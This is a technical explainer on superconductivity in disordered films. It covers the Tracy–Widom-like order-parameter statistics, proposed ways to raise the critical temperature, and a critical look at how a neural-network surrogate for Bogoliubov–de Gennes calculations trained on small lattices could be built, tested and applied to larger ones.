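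Lemarié and colleagues compared films with theory using the statistics of the order parameter, because its exact pattern differs from sample to sample. They scaled the order parameter to a number S between 0 and 1 and took its logarithm, so that a tenth of the typical value is as far from typical as ten times that value. They then subtracted the average of ln S and divided by its spread. This gives every sample's distribution the same centre and width, so that only the shapes differ.

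The distribution had the same shape in all three films, in solutions of the BdG equations for the disordered Hubbard model, and in two-dimensional versions of a second model in which whole pairs hop between sites. It is lopsided, with a long tail towards very weak superconductivity, and closely resembles a mirror image of the Tracy–Widom distribution, first found in random matrix theory. At the strongest disorder, the average of S is much larger than its typical value because a few sites with large S dominate the average.

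Three films are a small sample, and their curve departs from Tracy–Widom at high values of the order parameter. The films were also about 50 nanometres thick, much more than their coherence length, while the matching calculations were two-dimensional. Lemarié and colleagues found that the pair model gave a different curve on a branching network that is effectively infinite-dimensional, so the number of dimensions matters. Either the agreement with a two-dimensional model is somewhat lucky, or the curve's shape is less sensitive to thickness than this comparison suggests.

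The work provides a test for a surrogate, whose maps should follow the same curve all the way down the tail of weak sites. It also gives some reassurance about training on small samples. Lemarié and colleagues used up to 1,920 random samples per setting and reported that the distributions no longer depended on sample size in the cases they compared, which included BdG lattices of only 25×25 sites. A 24×24 sample can therefore contain the right mix of strong and weak sites, at least for those settings. The distributions count only single-site values, so they can't show whether the sample also contains the right connections between islands.

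Experimenters can now add disorder to a single film step by step instead of comparing several films. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectroscopic evidence of disorder-induced quantum phase transitions in monolayer Fe(Te,Se) superconductor*, deposited iron clusters on a single layer of an iron-based superconductor and tracked how its spectrum changed. Their two-dimensional film is closer in thickness to the lattice models, but its chemistry is far more complicated than that of the models, which use a single attraction U.

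### Can disorder help?

Disorder can strengthen pairs, so physicists have long asked whether it can also raise the temperature at which a material superconducts. Some theories predicted a large rise near the point where disorder turns a metal into an insulator. For weak disorder, later calculations cited in *Enhanced, phase coherent, multifractal-like, two-dimensional superconductivity* found a modest rise, and only if the attraction was weak enough.

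One objection is that a few strong islands don't make the whole sample superconducting. It came up in a dispute between the physicist I. M. Suslov and Mayoh and García-García (2015). Suslov had predicted that a small number of point-like impurities would greatly raise the critical temperature. Mayoh and García-García replied that no experiment or numerical calculation had ever found such a large rise, and that very likely none ever would. Both sides agreed that a high critical temperature found only in a few widely separated spots, each about the size of a lattice site, can't be the critical temperature of the sample.

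The Russian group that developed the network accepts this distinction, so it uses separate local and global critical temperatures. Its members have proposed two ways to raise the global temperature towards the local one.

The first is to arrange the defects. In *Spatial correlations in disorder* (2025), Neverov, Lukyanov and colleagues varied how strongly the disorder is correlated, so that it formed patches instead of varying independently from site to site. Above a certain degree of correlation, the difference between the two critical temperatures disappeared. According to HSE University's *Scientists Discover How Correlated Disorder Boosts Superconductivity*, when defects are random, isolated regions become superconducting first and connect only on further cooling. When defects are correlated, superconductivity appears throughout the modelled two-dimensional sample at once.

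Alexei Vagov, one of the physicists, says in the same release that controlling defects could lead to superconductors that work at much higher temperatures, "potentially even at room temperature". That claim goes well beyond the result. Two temperatures can meet because the lower one rises, the higher one falls, or both. *The impact of speckle disorder on a superfluid Fermi system* (2018) reported both in a related two-dimensional model with stronger pairing. Speckle is a grainy random pattern. With its strength held fixed, coarser grains raised the temperature at which the system became superfluid, but shrank the gap and lowered the temperature at which it formed. Correlation may thus let a material use more of its existing pairing, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen that pairing, which any route to room temperature would also require.

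### A clean band between the islands

The group's other proposal leaves the islands as they are and connects them through a second band, a group of electrons without disorder. In *Localization in materials with several conducting bands*, Neverov, Lukyanov and colleagues model both bands on a grid of 32×32 sites. One band has a strong attraction of 2t and impurities with an energy of 4t on half of its sites. The other has an attraction of t and no disorder. Single electrons stay in their own band, but pairs can move between the two, with a coupling of 0.25t.

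In the disordered band, Δ was practically zero between the islands. In the clean band it varied too, since it received pairs from the islands, but it never vanished. Neverov and colleagues derived a simple approximation for it:

Δ₂(i) = Δ₂⁰ + (g₁₂/g₁) Δ₁(i)

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the order parameters of the disordered and clean bands, g₁₂ is the coupling between the bands, and g₁ is the attraction in the disordered band. The first term, Δ₂⁰, is the same at every site. With these couplings, g₁₂/g₁ is one eighth. Just below the critical temperature of the system without disorder, the order parameter peaked at 0.365t in the disordered band and 0.085t in the clean band. By the formula, about 0.046t of the clean band's peak came from the disordered band's island at the same site. The remaining 0.039t was the uniform part, so the clean band kept nearly half of its peak value even between islands.

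The "quantum glue" in the title of HSE University's *Physicists Propose New Mechanism to Enhance Superconductivity with 'Quantum Glue'* is this uniform part. The calculation supports the image fairly well. As the temperature changed, the stiffness of the clean band followed the square of Δ₂⁰ closely and the square of the band's average Δ much less closely. This is expected for a row of links, where the current depends mostly on the weakest places.

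The stiffness lasted almost up to the raised local critical temperature of the disordered band. Neverov and colleagues repeated the calculation with other arrangements of impurities:

| Impurities in the disordered band | Share of sites | Critical temperature relative to no impurities |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 1.8 |
| Random but correlated | 70% | 1.9 |
| Regular stripes | 50% | 1.6 |
| Regular chessboard | 75% | 2.2 |

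Neverov and colleagues chose the parameters so that disorder would roughly double the critical temperature of the strong band, so these figures are not predictions. They found that a clean band can carry a supercurrent nearly up to that temperature, whatever its value. The largest rise came from a chessboard pattern, which isn't disordered, so the benefit seems to come from confining electrons to small regions, and randomness is just one way of doing that.

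The model fits some real materials better than others. Closer fits include magnesium diboride, a superconductor with two bands that impurities can affect to different degrees, and engineered stacks of alternating clean and dirty layers. Even for these, the model is generous in assuming that one band is completely clean. If single electrons tunnel between the bands strongly enough to mix them completely, Neverov and colleagues expect the mechanism to survive only if one of the resulting bands is still relatively clean.

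They answer the objection about isolated islands by calculating the stiffness instead of relying on Δ. But this is a mean-field stiffness, and they warn that it leaves out thermal fluctuations and needs caution when the disorder is strong. They still expect the results to hold. They argue that a second band is known to suppress fluctuations in other two-band superconductors, and that strong disorder in effect raises the number of dimensions, which makes fluctuations less important.

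Those reasons for optimism still need a calculation to back them up, because in a truly two-dimensional film, heat creates pairs of vortices that turn in opposite directions. These pairs separate and destroy the supercurrent while the mean-field stiffness is still above zero. *Inhomogeneous phase stiffness in two-dimensional s-wave disordered superconductors* describes how large clusters of weakly superconducting regions can generate such pairs. For a two-dimensional film, the factor of 1.8 is therefore an upper limit on the gain in the temperature at which resistance disappears. The actual gain depends on how stiff the clean band remains as the sample warms. Calculating it would require simulating the two-band model with phases that are free to fluctuate.

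## How the network was built, trained and tested

The announcement very probably describes a paper that Neverov, Lukyanov, Krasavin and Vagov published in *Physical Review B* in January 2026 (volume 113, article 024515). Hložný and colleagues cite it as an example of machine learning applied to superconductivity. Its authors come from the institutions in the announcement and had worked together on disordered superconductors for years, and the date fits a news report in early March. MEPhI's staff page *Neverov Vyacheslav D* lists ten publications from 2022 to 2025, on subjects including disorder, magnetic fields and barium bismuth oxide. None of the titles mentions a neural network, so the network seems to be a new direction for a group that already had a working BdG solver.

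The site www1.ru only outlines the method, without giving the architecture, the loss function, the number of training samples, the range of disorder, the error or the speed. But the task narrows several of these choices, because most simple designs can't go from a 24×24 grid to a 100×100 one.

### The training samples

A training example for this task pairs a map of random site energies with the map of Δ that the BdG loop calculates from it. The group's earlier papers show how it usually sets up such calculations. *Exploring disorder correlations in superconducting systems*, a 2024 paper on Neverov's list, uses a flat grid with periodic boundary conditions. An electron that hops off one side of the grid reappears on the opposite side, so the sample has no edges.

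Open edges affect a larger share of sites on small grids than on large ones. If a 24×24 grid had open edges, 92 of its 576 sites, or 16 per cent, would lack at least one neighbour, compared with 4 per cent on a 100×100 grid. If the network were trained on open samples, edge sites would therefore be four times as common in training as in use.

According to the same paper, the group used mean-field theory on a flat grid as a qualitative guide to a three-dimensional material. Fluctuations make the theory inaccurate for a strictly two-dimensional material, but they matter less in three dimensions. A three-dimensional grid would take far more computation, since a cube with only 24 sites a side has 13,824 sites, more than the 10,000 in a 100×100 sample.

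A flat grid has a drawback for studying islands. Sites marked at random form a connected path across a large square grid once they make up about 59 per cent of it, while 31 per cent is enough on a cubic grid. Islands aren't random sites, but they too can connect more easily in three dimensions. A network trained on flat samples will probably show some islands as separate that would be connected in a thick film.

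The range of disorder strengths and patterns in the training set limits what the network can learn. A training set with only weak disorder would contain no examples of islands, and one with only independent site energies would lack the smoother patterns that Neverov and colleagues studied in 2024.

### From site energies to a map of Δ

In the simplest kind of neural network, a separate weight connects each input to each output. A single layer that maps 576 site energies to 576 values of Δ this way has 331,776 weights, one for each combination of input site and output site. It has no weights for a 577th site, so it can't process a larger sample.

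The usual solution is a convolutional network, which applies the same small rule at every site. In its simplest form, one layer calculates

h′(i) = max(0, b + Σⱼ w(j − i) h(j))

Here h(j) is the layer's input at site j, and the sum runs over site i and the eight sites around it. Training adjusts b and the nine values of w. Each w depends only on the position of j relative to i, so the same ten numbers apply at every site, whatever the size of the grid.

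In practice, a layer handles many maps at once, called channels, and each can pick up a different feature of the disorder. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,928 weights, about a ninth as many as the fully connected layer. The number of weights is the same for a 24×24 sample and a 100×100 one.

Another suitable design predicts Δ at one site from a patch of the disorder centred on it, then repeats this for every site. In both designs, the prediction for a site depends only on a limited area around it, called the receptive field. Each convolutional layer of the kind above extends this area by one site in every direction, so ten layers cover 21×21 sites.

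Hložný and colleagues also used a convolutional network, but theirs predicts the type of pairing and a few parameters for a whole image. It starts with the layers of VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, then averages each resulting map down to 7×7 values and combines all the maps into one list to make these predictions. A surrogate for the BdG equations has to give one value of Δ per site, so it must keep the full grid or restore it at the end. It can't end the way their network does, because the averaging loses the positions of the islands.

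They also tried ConvNeXt, a more recent design. With roughly 5,000 training images, the simpler VGG network trained more stably and performed about as well or slightly better. A network for maps of Δ needn't be elaborate either, especially if the training set is small.

The network's convolutions also need to account for the samples being periodic. A convolution needs neighbours for the outermost sites, and many programs fill in zeros by default, which would introduce an edge that the training samples don't have. After five layers, the zeros would affect two-thirds of the sites on a 24×24 grid but only a fifth of those on a 100×100 grid, so the network would behave differently on the two. Wrapping the grid around, as in the equations, avoids this problem.

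### What the network has to know besides the disorder

Site energies determine Δ only if everything else stays fixed. In the one-site example, an energy of 0.6 gives Δ = 0.8 when the attraction is 2, but 0.45 when the attraction is 1.5. A network that receives only the site energies would predict the same Δ in both cases. It therefore needs the attraction as an extra input, unless all its training samples have the same attraction, in which case its predictions hold only for that value. The same applies to temperature and average electron density.

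The chemical potential μ is harder to handle because it depends on every site in the sample. The BdG loop adjusts it to keep the average density at its chosen value. Adding the same energy to all sites raises μ by that amount and leaves the map of Δ unchanged. A network that receives only part of the sample cannot distinguish a shift of the whole sample from a shift in that part alone.

The shift isn't negligible on a small grid. For energies spread evenly between −2t and 2t, the average over 576 sites typically differs from zero by about 0.05t, a third of the value of Δ that Ghosal and colleagues calculated for a clean system. Over 10,000 sites, it differs by only about 0.01t. Subtracting each sample's average energy before training removes most of this problem. Supplying the exact μ would remove all of it, but μ for a new sample is known only after the loop has run.

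A map of Δ that solves the equations still solves them when every sign is reversed. If half the training solutions were positive and half negative, the network would get its lowest average error by predicting about zero everywhere. Starting every BdG calculation from a positive guess prevents this.

Hložný and colleagues dealt with a similar ambiguity. One of their parameters is an angle θ that describes a mixture of two kinds of pairing, and rotating it by 180 degrees gives the same physics. They therefore trained the network to predict sin 2θ and cos 2θ, which the rotation doesn't change. They couldn't resolve another ambiguity this way, because two of their pairing types produced almost identical images, and they concluded that it was best to merge them into one class. A surrogate is less prone to such ambiguity because it works forwards, from the disorder to Δ, and the disorder usually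 determines a single solution apart from the sign.

A complete BdG solution includes both a map of Δ and the electron density at every site. The density is needed to rebuild the matrix because the Hartree shift depends on it. A surrogate that predicts both would let a physicist calculate the energy gap and the stiffness with one diagonalisation.

### Choosing the loss

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For maps, programmers often choose the mean squared error:

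L = (1/N) Σᵢ (Pᵢ − Δᵢ)²

where Pᵢ is the predicted value at site i and N is the number of sites. This loss can overlook the weak places that decide whether islands are connected. Take a sample in which a tenth of the sites have Δ = 0.3t and the others have Δ = 0.005t. A network that predicts exactly zero everywhere between the islands adds no more to the loss than one that gets the islands wrong by 5 per cent. Yet the first network has cut every connection in the sample, while the second has the pattern nearly right.

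Comparing logarithms of Δ gives weak sites more influence, so predicting 0.01t where the answer is 0.005t counts as much as predicting 0.6t where it is 0.3t. This loss needs a sensible lower cut-off, because the logarithm of zero is infinite and because training would otherwise concentrate on sites too weak to carry any useful current. A weighted sum of the two losses is a reasonable compromise. Hložný and colleagues combined two losses this way, one for the type of pairing and one for the parameters.

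### How much larger the samples were

www1.ru gives a figure of "over 100×100 atoms" without an upper limit, and doesn't mention an exact solution for any sample larger than 24×24. A 100×100 sample is only about 4 times as wide as a training sample. A sample with a hundred times as many sites as a training sample would be 240×240.

| Sample | Sites | Sites relative to 24×24 | Diagonalisation work per round relative to 24×24 |
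|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24 | 576 | 1 | 1 |
| 48×48 | 2,304 | 4 | 64 |
| 100×100 | 10,000 | 17 | 5,200 |
| 240×240 | 57,600 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

"Hundreds of times larger" would therefore be correct for the BdG matrix of a 100×100 sample but not for the sample itself. The matrix has about 300 times as many entries as the one for a training sample. A sample 200 times larger than a training sample would measure about 340×340 sites.

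Comparing the network with exact solutions would not have been difficult at intermediate sizes. If a 24×24 sample takes one second per round, a 48×48 sample takes about a minute, so 100 rounds take less than two hours. The work of Fan and García-García shows that a check at 100×100 sites was also possible, at least for a few samples.

### What a convincing test would involve

The easiest test uses new 24×24 samples. Even here, an average error means little unless the strength of the disorder is also given. At weak disorder, Δ is almost the same at every site, so a program that always predicts the clean value will have a small error without having learned anything. It is useful to compare the network with simple alternatives, such as one uniform value per sample or a formula that uses only the site's own energy. The network has to beat these by a wide margin at strong disorder, where the islands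 are.

The test samples also must not be near-copies of the training samples. A periodic square sample can be shifted in 576 ways and rotated or reflected in eight, which gives 4,608 versions with the same solution apart from position and orientation. If some versions were in the training set and others in the test set, the test would be too easy. Similarly, Stosiek and colleagues saved time by solving one random sample and then scaling up its disorder. With this method, all versions of one sample, whatever their disorder strength, belong in the same set, because their islands may lie in much the same places.

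For a large sample, a physicist can check a prediction without running the whole BdG loop. They put the predicted Δ and density into the matrix and run one round of the loop. If the prediction is a self-consistent solution, the output matches it. On a 100×100 sample, this takes one diagonalisation instead of perhaps a hundred.

But a small change doesn't always mean a small error. In the one-site example, each round multiplies the remaining error by a factor of 4ξ²/U², so

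error = change in one round / (1 − 4ξ²/U²)

With U = 2, the error is about 1.6 times the change at ξ = 0.6 and ten times at ξ = 0.95. A site close to the point where pairing disappears can therefore look nearly self-consistent even when its Δ is far off, so this check needs at least a few full solutions alongside it.

Comparing the stiffness calculated from the predicted and exact maps would show whether the network preserves the connections between islands. A physicist could also mark all sites above a chosen Δ in each map and check which of them are connected. This takes less computation, but the result depends on the chosen Δ.

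### How fast it could be

Once trained, almost any network of this kind will be very fast. A convolutional network with ten layers of 64 channels does about 370,000 multiplications per site, or 3.7 billion for a 100×100 sample, which a modern laptop can do in less than a second. One round of diagonalisation takes at least 8 trillion multiplications, and one of the kernel polynomial method, with a polynomial of order 1,024, takes about 1.2 trillion. Over a loop of 100 rounds, the kernel polynomial method would do more than 30,000 times as much arithmetic as the network. These figures are estimates for an ordinary network, and the Moscow network may be larger or smaller.

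This gain requires solving the training samples first. If the physicists used 5,000 of them, about as many as Hložný and colleagues did, diagonalising these samples of 24×24 sites would take about as much work as diagonalising a single 100×100 sample. Using the network instead of diagonalisation would therefore save enough work on one large sample to make up for producing the training set.

The network has less of an advantage over the kernel polynomial method. If that method takes as long as diagonalisation at 24×24 sites, it could solve about 17 large samples in the computing time used to make the training set. Training the network then takes further time. Solving the equations directly therefore makes more sense for a handful of large samples. The network becomes worthwhile when a study needs hundreds of samples or many strengths of disorder, as studies of the full distribution of Δ do.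 *Disordered thin-film superconductors* describes a study that combines both approaches, using machine learning with a large-scale mean-field solver.

A more cautious option is to use the network only for the first guess in the BdG loop. The final answer would then be as accurate as any other mean-field solution, and a poor prediction would only make the calculation take longer. However, this saves much less time. At a site where each round leaves 90 per cent of the error, reducing the error to 0.1 per cent takes about 56 rounds from 30 per cent and about 33 from 3 per cent. A prediction ten times closer to the answer saves only around 40 per cent of the rounds, unless the solver also uses one of the faster update rules.

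### What the large maps can show

The findings in the announcement are qualitative: www1.ru reports no critical strength of disorder and no size for the islands.

A larger map is most useful for studying the connections between islands. If neighbouring islands are eight sites apart, a 24×24 sample has room for nine islands in three rows of three, and a chain of three is enough to cross it. A 100×100 sample has room for about 150 islands, and a chain must link at least 12 or 13 of them to cross it. In the small sample, a few chance connections or gaps can determine whether the whole grid looks superconducting. Physicists can average over many small samples, but each one still shows only whether three islands connect.

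The claim about when superconductivity disappears depends on the network's inputs. Heating reduces Δ in the BdG equations until it vanishes everywhere, so a network trained at several temperatures could predict how the islands shrink and fade. If it was trained at only one temperature, it could predict only the effect of increasing disorder, which never brings the BdG stiffness to zero.

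## Why training on small samples can work for large ones, and when it fails

A network that applies one rule at every site can produce a map of Δ for a grid of any size. Nothing in the network guarantees that the map is right, so the case for taking a rule learned on 24×24 sites and using it on 100×100 rests on the physics. It has four premises:

1. Δ at a site depends almost only on the disorder within some distance of it.
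2. That distance fits inside a training sample.
3. The same rule holds at every site.
4. The large sample contains no local pattern that is absent from the training samples.

If all four hold, then as far as any single site is concerned, a large sample is just a set of overlapping small ones.

### How far the influence of a defect reaches

Electron waves can extend across a whole sample, so it isn't obvious that Δ should depend only on nearby disorder. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning predictions for local electronic properties of disordered correlated electron systems*, appeal to a principle that Walter Kohn called "nearsightedness". When many electrons contribute to a quantity such as the density at a site, the effects of a distant change on their separate waves largely cancel. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning electron correlation in a disordered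 medium*, write that correlations between sites fade exponentially with distance in an insulator but only as a power of the distance in a metal, and that disorder makes them fade faster. A superconductor resembles a metal over distances shorter than the coherence length, but its energy gap makes it more like an insulator over longer distances.

The range varies greatly between materials. In the graphene calculation described earlier, Δ recovers within a few unit cells of each impurity, but *High-resolution real-space evaluation of the self-energy operator of disordered lattices* notes that in some cases the disturbance extends for a few dozen nanometres.

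In a periodic 24×24 sample, no site is more than 12 sites away from another along either axis. Suppose the influence of a defect falls as exp(−d/ℓ), where d is the distance and ℓ the coherence length. If ℓ is two sites, as Neverov and colleagues reported for a disordered sample with an attraction of 2t, about 0.2 per cent of the influence remains at a distance of 12. With their value of four sites for a clean sample, 5 per cent remains. With the ten sites that Ghosal and colleagues estimated for a clean sample at 1.5t, 30 per cent remains, and periodic copies of each site's surroundings noticeably affect it. This probably does little harm at very weak disorder, where Δ hardly varies, and strong disorder shortens ℓ. Problems are more likely in between, where disorder is strong enough to make Δ uneven but too weak to shorten ℓ much.

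The self-consistent loop can also stretch the range, because a change in Δ at one site alters its neighbours, which alter theirs. A simple row of sites shows how. Let Δ at each site equal a local contribution plus a fraction r of the average Δ of its two neighbours. The effect of a change at one site then shrinks by a factor x with each further site, where

x = (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r

At r = 0.8, x is 0.5, and the effect falls below 1 per cent within 7 sites. This takes 23 sites at r = 0.98 and 73 at r = 0.998. In the BdG equations for a uniform sample, the quantity corresponding to r approaches 1 as the sample warms towards the temperature at which Δ vanishes, so a 24×24 sample is too small just below that temperature.

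Physicists could measure the range directly by solving a 48×48 sample exactly, drawing new site energies everywhere outside a 21×21 window, and solving it again. The typical change in Δ at the centre of the window limits how accurate any network that receives only those 21×21 energies can be, however well trained. A dozen such pairs would be enough for one setting of the disorder, the attraction and the temperature.

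### One rule for every site

The model's hopping energy, attraction and chemical potential are the same at every site, so if the whole pattern of site energies moves three sites to the right on a periodic grid, the map of Δ does too. A convolutional network has this property by construction because it uses the same weights at every site.

In a convolutional network, each output also depends only on nearby sites. With 3×3 filters, L layers cover a window 2L + 1 sites wide. Ten layers cover 21 sites, which fits inside a training sample, but twelve cover 25, one more than the width of the sample. Because the sample is periodic, the first and last columns of that window are the same. A network could learn to rely on this repetition, which doesn't exist in a 100×100 sample. These figures are only illustrative, since the Moscow network may not be convolutional.

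The full width is an upper limit on what a network uses. Along one row, inputs can reach the output through ten layers by 59,049 routes, and only one of them starts at the outermost site on a given side. If all the weights were equal, about two-thirds of the influence would come from within two sites of the centre. Training can change the weights, but a network may still have a much shorter reach than its design allows. Cybiński (2024) used class activation mapping, which marks the parts of an input that matter most to a network's output, to make a quantum-phase classifier easier to trust. A similar map for a surrogate would show whether it uses inputs from distances comparable to the coherence length.

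The symmetry is weaker outside the simplest model, because the edges of a real film differ from its middle and its thickness may vary from one side to the other. A magnetic field causes a subtler problem, because when the pattern of disorder shifts, the amplitude of Δ shifts with it but the phase of Δ doesn't simply do the same. Fan and García-García include the field by giving each hop between sites a phase, and these hopping phases vary from place to place even when the field is uniform. A network for samples in a field would therefore need a different design.

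### Patterns that small samples lack

No training set can include every arrangement of random energies, even on a patch of a few sites, so the network has to interpolate between the arrangements it was trained on. It will do worst on arrangements unlike any in the training set.

Rare local patterns are less of a problem for a single large sample than for a large set of them. If the Moscow physicists used 5,000 training samples, the training set contained 2.88 million sites, the same number as 288 samples of 100×100. A pattern that occurs at one site in a million would appear about three times in the training set, but in only about one large sample out of a hundred. The network is fast enough to run on many large samples, however. A thousand of them contain 10 million sites, and some of those sites will have surroundings rarer than any in the training set. Rare sites have little effect on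 the average Δ, but they may matter a lot in a study of the weakest places.

Patterns wider than 24 sites can't occur in the training set. The simplest is a slow drift in the average site energy. The chemical potential adjusts to each sample, so only energies relative to the sample's average matter. A window of 21×21 sites covers three-quarters of a training sample, so its average must be close to the sample's. In a 100×100 sample, the window covers less than a twentieth, so its average can differ more. For energies spread evenly between −2t and 2t, the typical difference is 0.027t in training and 0.054t in the large sample. Large samples will therefore regularly contain regions that are richer or poorer in electrons than most of those in the training set. This shift in average energy is small compared with the disorder, but it affects whole regions in the same direction.

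Larger grids can also reveal kinds of order that don't appear on small ones. Fan and García-García increased the grid size from the earlier limit of 36×36 sites to 100×100, which let them identify several arrangements of vortices, including an unexpected rectangular one, as they varied the magnetic field and the disorder. Vortices repel one another over long distances, so a small periodic sample restricts how they can arrange themselves. The model without a field has no vortices at low temperature and may have no order that appears only in large samples. If it does, a network trained on 24×24 samples is poorly suited to finding it.

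A network that can handle samples of any size can still go wrong when the disorder strength or temperature is outside its training range. Nain, Dee and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks as low-cost surrogates for impurity solvers in quantum embedding methods*, trained a neural network to replace part of another self-consistent calculation. It was about as accurate as the conventional solver at temperatures within its training range, but noticeably less accurate at temperatures below that range.

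### What happened when others changed the size

Ma and colleagues provide good evidence for locality, though their model doesn't describe a superconductor. They used a Hubbard model with random site energies, in which electrons on the same site repel each other. Their solver, the Gutzwiller method, repeats two steps until the values settle, much like the BdG loop. They assembled 900,000 training examples and 237,600 test examples, each for a single site, from solutions on 30×30 lattices. The network received the energies of the 89 sites within a radius of about five and predicted four local quantities. For three of them, including the electron density and the probability that two electrons share the site, the average error was between 0.005 and 0.007. Training with other radii made little difference to the predictions.

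Their task was easier because each quantity roughly followed a smooth curve when plotted against the site's own energy, whereas Δ depends heavily on the surrounding sites. Mixing their examples at random also made it easier. If they mixed single sites rather than whole lattices, many test sites had neighbours in the training set, so the test was less independent than it looks.

Liu and colleagues made a jump in size very similar to the Moscow one. They trained on 16×16 lattices of the same repulsive model and applied the network to 100×100 lattices, which have 39 times as many sites. Their training data came from variational Monte Carlo, which includes correlations between sites that the Gutzwiller method ignores, so this was a harder test of locality. They averaged the network's predictions over 50 random samples. Both the average probability of double occupation and its spread from site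 to site agreed with the Monte Carlo results.

But the Monte Carlo results in that comparison came from 16×16 lattices. Liu and colleagues estimate that their method's computing time grows as between the third and the sixth power of the number of sites, so a 100×100 lattice would take at least 60,000 times as long as a 16×16 one. Agreement between averages at two sizes shows that the network doesn't drift badly, but not that the large maps are right at each site. The weakest disorder Liu and colleagues used also corresponds to V = 3t in the notation of Ghosal and colleagues, which is strong enough to form islands, and locality is easiest to satisfy at that strength. The Moscow physicists are better placed to test their network because the BdG equations can be solved directly on a 100×100 lattice.

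Margalit, Lesser and colleagues (2022) used a different method to reach larger sizes in *RG-Inspired Neural Networks for Computing Topological Invariants*. They predicted the Chern number, an integer that describes the whole sample and counts the one-way channels along the edge of certain superconductors. Their design borrows from the renormalization group, a method in which physicists repeatedly replace small blocks of sites with single effective sites. One network computes the Chern number of a 4×4 lattice and was right for 99.0 per cent of samples. A second network shrinks an 8×8 lattice to an equivalent 4×4 one, and the two together were right for 98.7 per cent. But when the researchers applied the second network twice to handle 16×16 lattices, accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent.

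To fix this, Margalit and colleagues started the shrinking network from a simple rule that averages neighbouring sites, then refined it by training. Accuracy on 16×16 lattices rose from 91.9 per cent to a peak of 95.6, then declined even as accuracy on the 8×8 training size kept improving. They stopped training at the peak, so they needed solved 16×16 lattices to know when to stop, although they never trained on any.

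Because of that decline, selecting a network by its error on small samples is risky. If the Moscow physicists chose theirs by its performance on 24×24 samples alone, they may have passed over a version that works better on large ones. Testing networks against a few solutions at an intermediate size would guard against this. Solving twenty 48×48 samples takes about as much computation as solving 1,280 samples of 24×24, or roughly a quarter of a training set of 5,000.

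Others have included larger systems in the training set. Mujal, Martínez Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised learning of few dirty bosons with variable particle number*, predicted the lowest energy of a few repelling atoms in a random pattern of light. Their network accepts a sample of any length because its last convolutional layer feeds into global pooling, which keeps only the strongest response of each filter across the whole sample. Here they fixed the length and varied the number of atoms from one to four. They could solve 600,000 examples with one atom but only 270 with four. When the network extrapolated to more atoms than the training set contained, its accuracy depended on how strongly the atoms repelled each other. Adding a few examples with the larger number of atoms to many with fewer made the predictions consistently accurate. The pooling makes this network unsuitable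 for maps of Δ, but a mixed training set would work just as well for them.

Taylor and Das Sarma (2026), in *Large Scale Optimization of Disordered Hubbard Models through Tensor and Neural Networks*, found they needed such a mixture. They studied grids of quantum dots, tiny traps for single electrons that may serve as parts of quantum computers. Their network works in the opposite direction from a BdG surrogate, inferring the energies of the dots from how the electrons rearrange as an experimenter changes the voltages. On 6,500 simulated grids of 3×3 dots, the network reached an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

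When the researchers applied the model trained on small grids to the middle of a 5×5 grid, it still seemed to put the energies in the right order, but with a systematic offset. They corrected the offset by adding 200 simulated 5×5 grids to the training data. R² for the central dot was then 0.98, with a typical error of 0.06 on energies between −0.5 and 0.5. When the other properties of the dots were also unknown, R² was 0.93 for the small grids and 0.91 for the large ones.

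The offset probably comes from the edges. Eight of the nine dots in a 3×3 grid lie on its edge, and in a 5×5 grid those eight would have more neighbours, whose electrons repel theirs. The 3×3 grid is therefore too small to include all the surroundings that matter. A periodic 24×24 sample with a short coherence length is much less affected, because it has no edges and the relevant surroundings are small enough to fit inside it.

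Taylor and Das Sarma also tried a vision transformer, a design in which any part of the input can directly affect any other. It transferred to the larger grid much worse than a convolutional network did, and they suspect it had fitted long-range details of the 3×3 data. The result supports simple local designs only indirectly, because their convolutions run over the voltage settings, not the dots.

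| Work | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 30×30 | 30×30 | Average error 0.005–0.007 for three local quantities |
| Liu and colleagues | 16×16 | 100×100 | Averages agree with 16×16 solutions |
| Margalit and colleagues, ordinary start | 4×4 and 8×8 | 16×16 | 72.5% correct |
| Margalit and colleagues, averaging start | 4×4 and 8×8 | 16×16 | 95.6% correct |
| Taylor and Das Sarma | 3×3 and 200 grids of 5×5 | 5×5 | R² of 0.98 |

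### Near the transition, and for the sample as a whole

Close to the transition from superconductor to insulator, the phases of different islands become correlated over very long distances. The BdG equations leave out the fluctuations that drive this transition, so Δ may remain a local quantity there, and a network may still predict it well. But it becomes difficult to infer the behaviour of the sample from a map of Δ.

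On a grid with randomly marked sites, a connected path across the grid forms when the share p of marked sites reaches about 59 per cent. As p approaches this threshold, the typical width of a connected cluster grows roughly as |p − 0.59| to the power −4/3. If the constant in front is taken as one, clusters are wider than 24 sites when p is within about 9 percentage points of the threshold, and wider than 100 sites within about 3 points. These numbers are only a guide for islands, but they suggest that 100×100 samples can get considerably closer to the point where islands link up than samples 24 sites wide, though they are also too small very near that point.

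Superfluid stiffness is even harder for a local rule to predict because it depends on connections across the whole sample. Suppose a barrier of 100 weak links runs across a 100×100 sample, and each link has a strength of 0.01, compared with 1 for an ordinary link. Their combined strength is 1. Replacing one of them with an ordinary link raises the total to 1.99, so the barrier becomes almost twice as stiff even though only one of the sample's 20,000 links has changed. The prediction of a network that adds up local contributions would barely change. If a network were instead trained to predict stiffness directly from 24×24 samples, its training data would also contain no barrier longer than 24 sites.

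The shrinking network of Margalit and colleagues is a more promising model for such quantities. Two rounds of halving would reduce a 96×96 sample to 24×24. But their target was a whole number, so small errors need not change the answer. Stiffness varies continuously and can fall a hundredfold, so errors in each round would carry through to the result. It seems safer to calculate stiffness from the predicted map of Δ, using one diagonalisation.

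The energy gap needs the same treatment. The local gap can be read off the map of Δ in a uniform superconductor, but not in a disordered one. *Disordered thin-film superconductors* reports that only a low correlation between the two remains even at weak disorder, so a perfect map of Δ would still give the wrong picture of where the gap is large.

### Checking and correcting a large prediction

The check described earlier, one round of the BdG loop, can also help explain an error. Subtracting the predicted Δ from the new one gives a map of the change. A large change on one or two islands suggests a local pattern that the training set lacked. A small change in the same direction over a wide area points to something that the whole sample determines, such as the chemical potential. The kernel polynomial method can calculate the new Δ at selected sites only, so a full map isn't always necessary.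 Checking 200 random sites in a 100×100 sample takes a fiftieth of the work of a full round.

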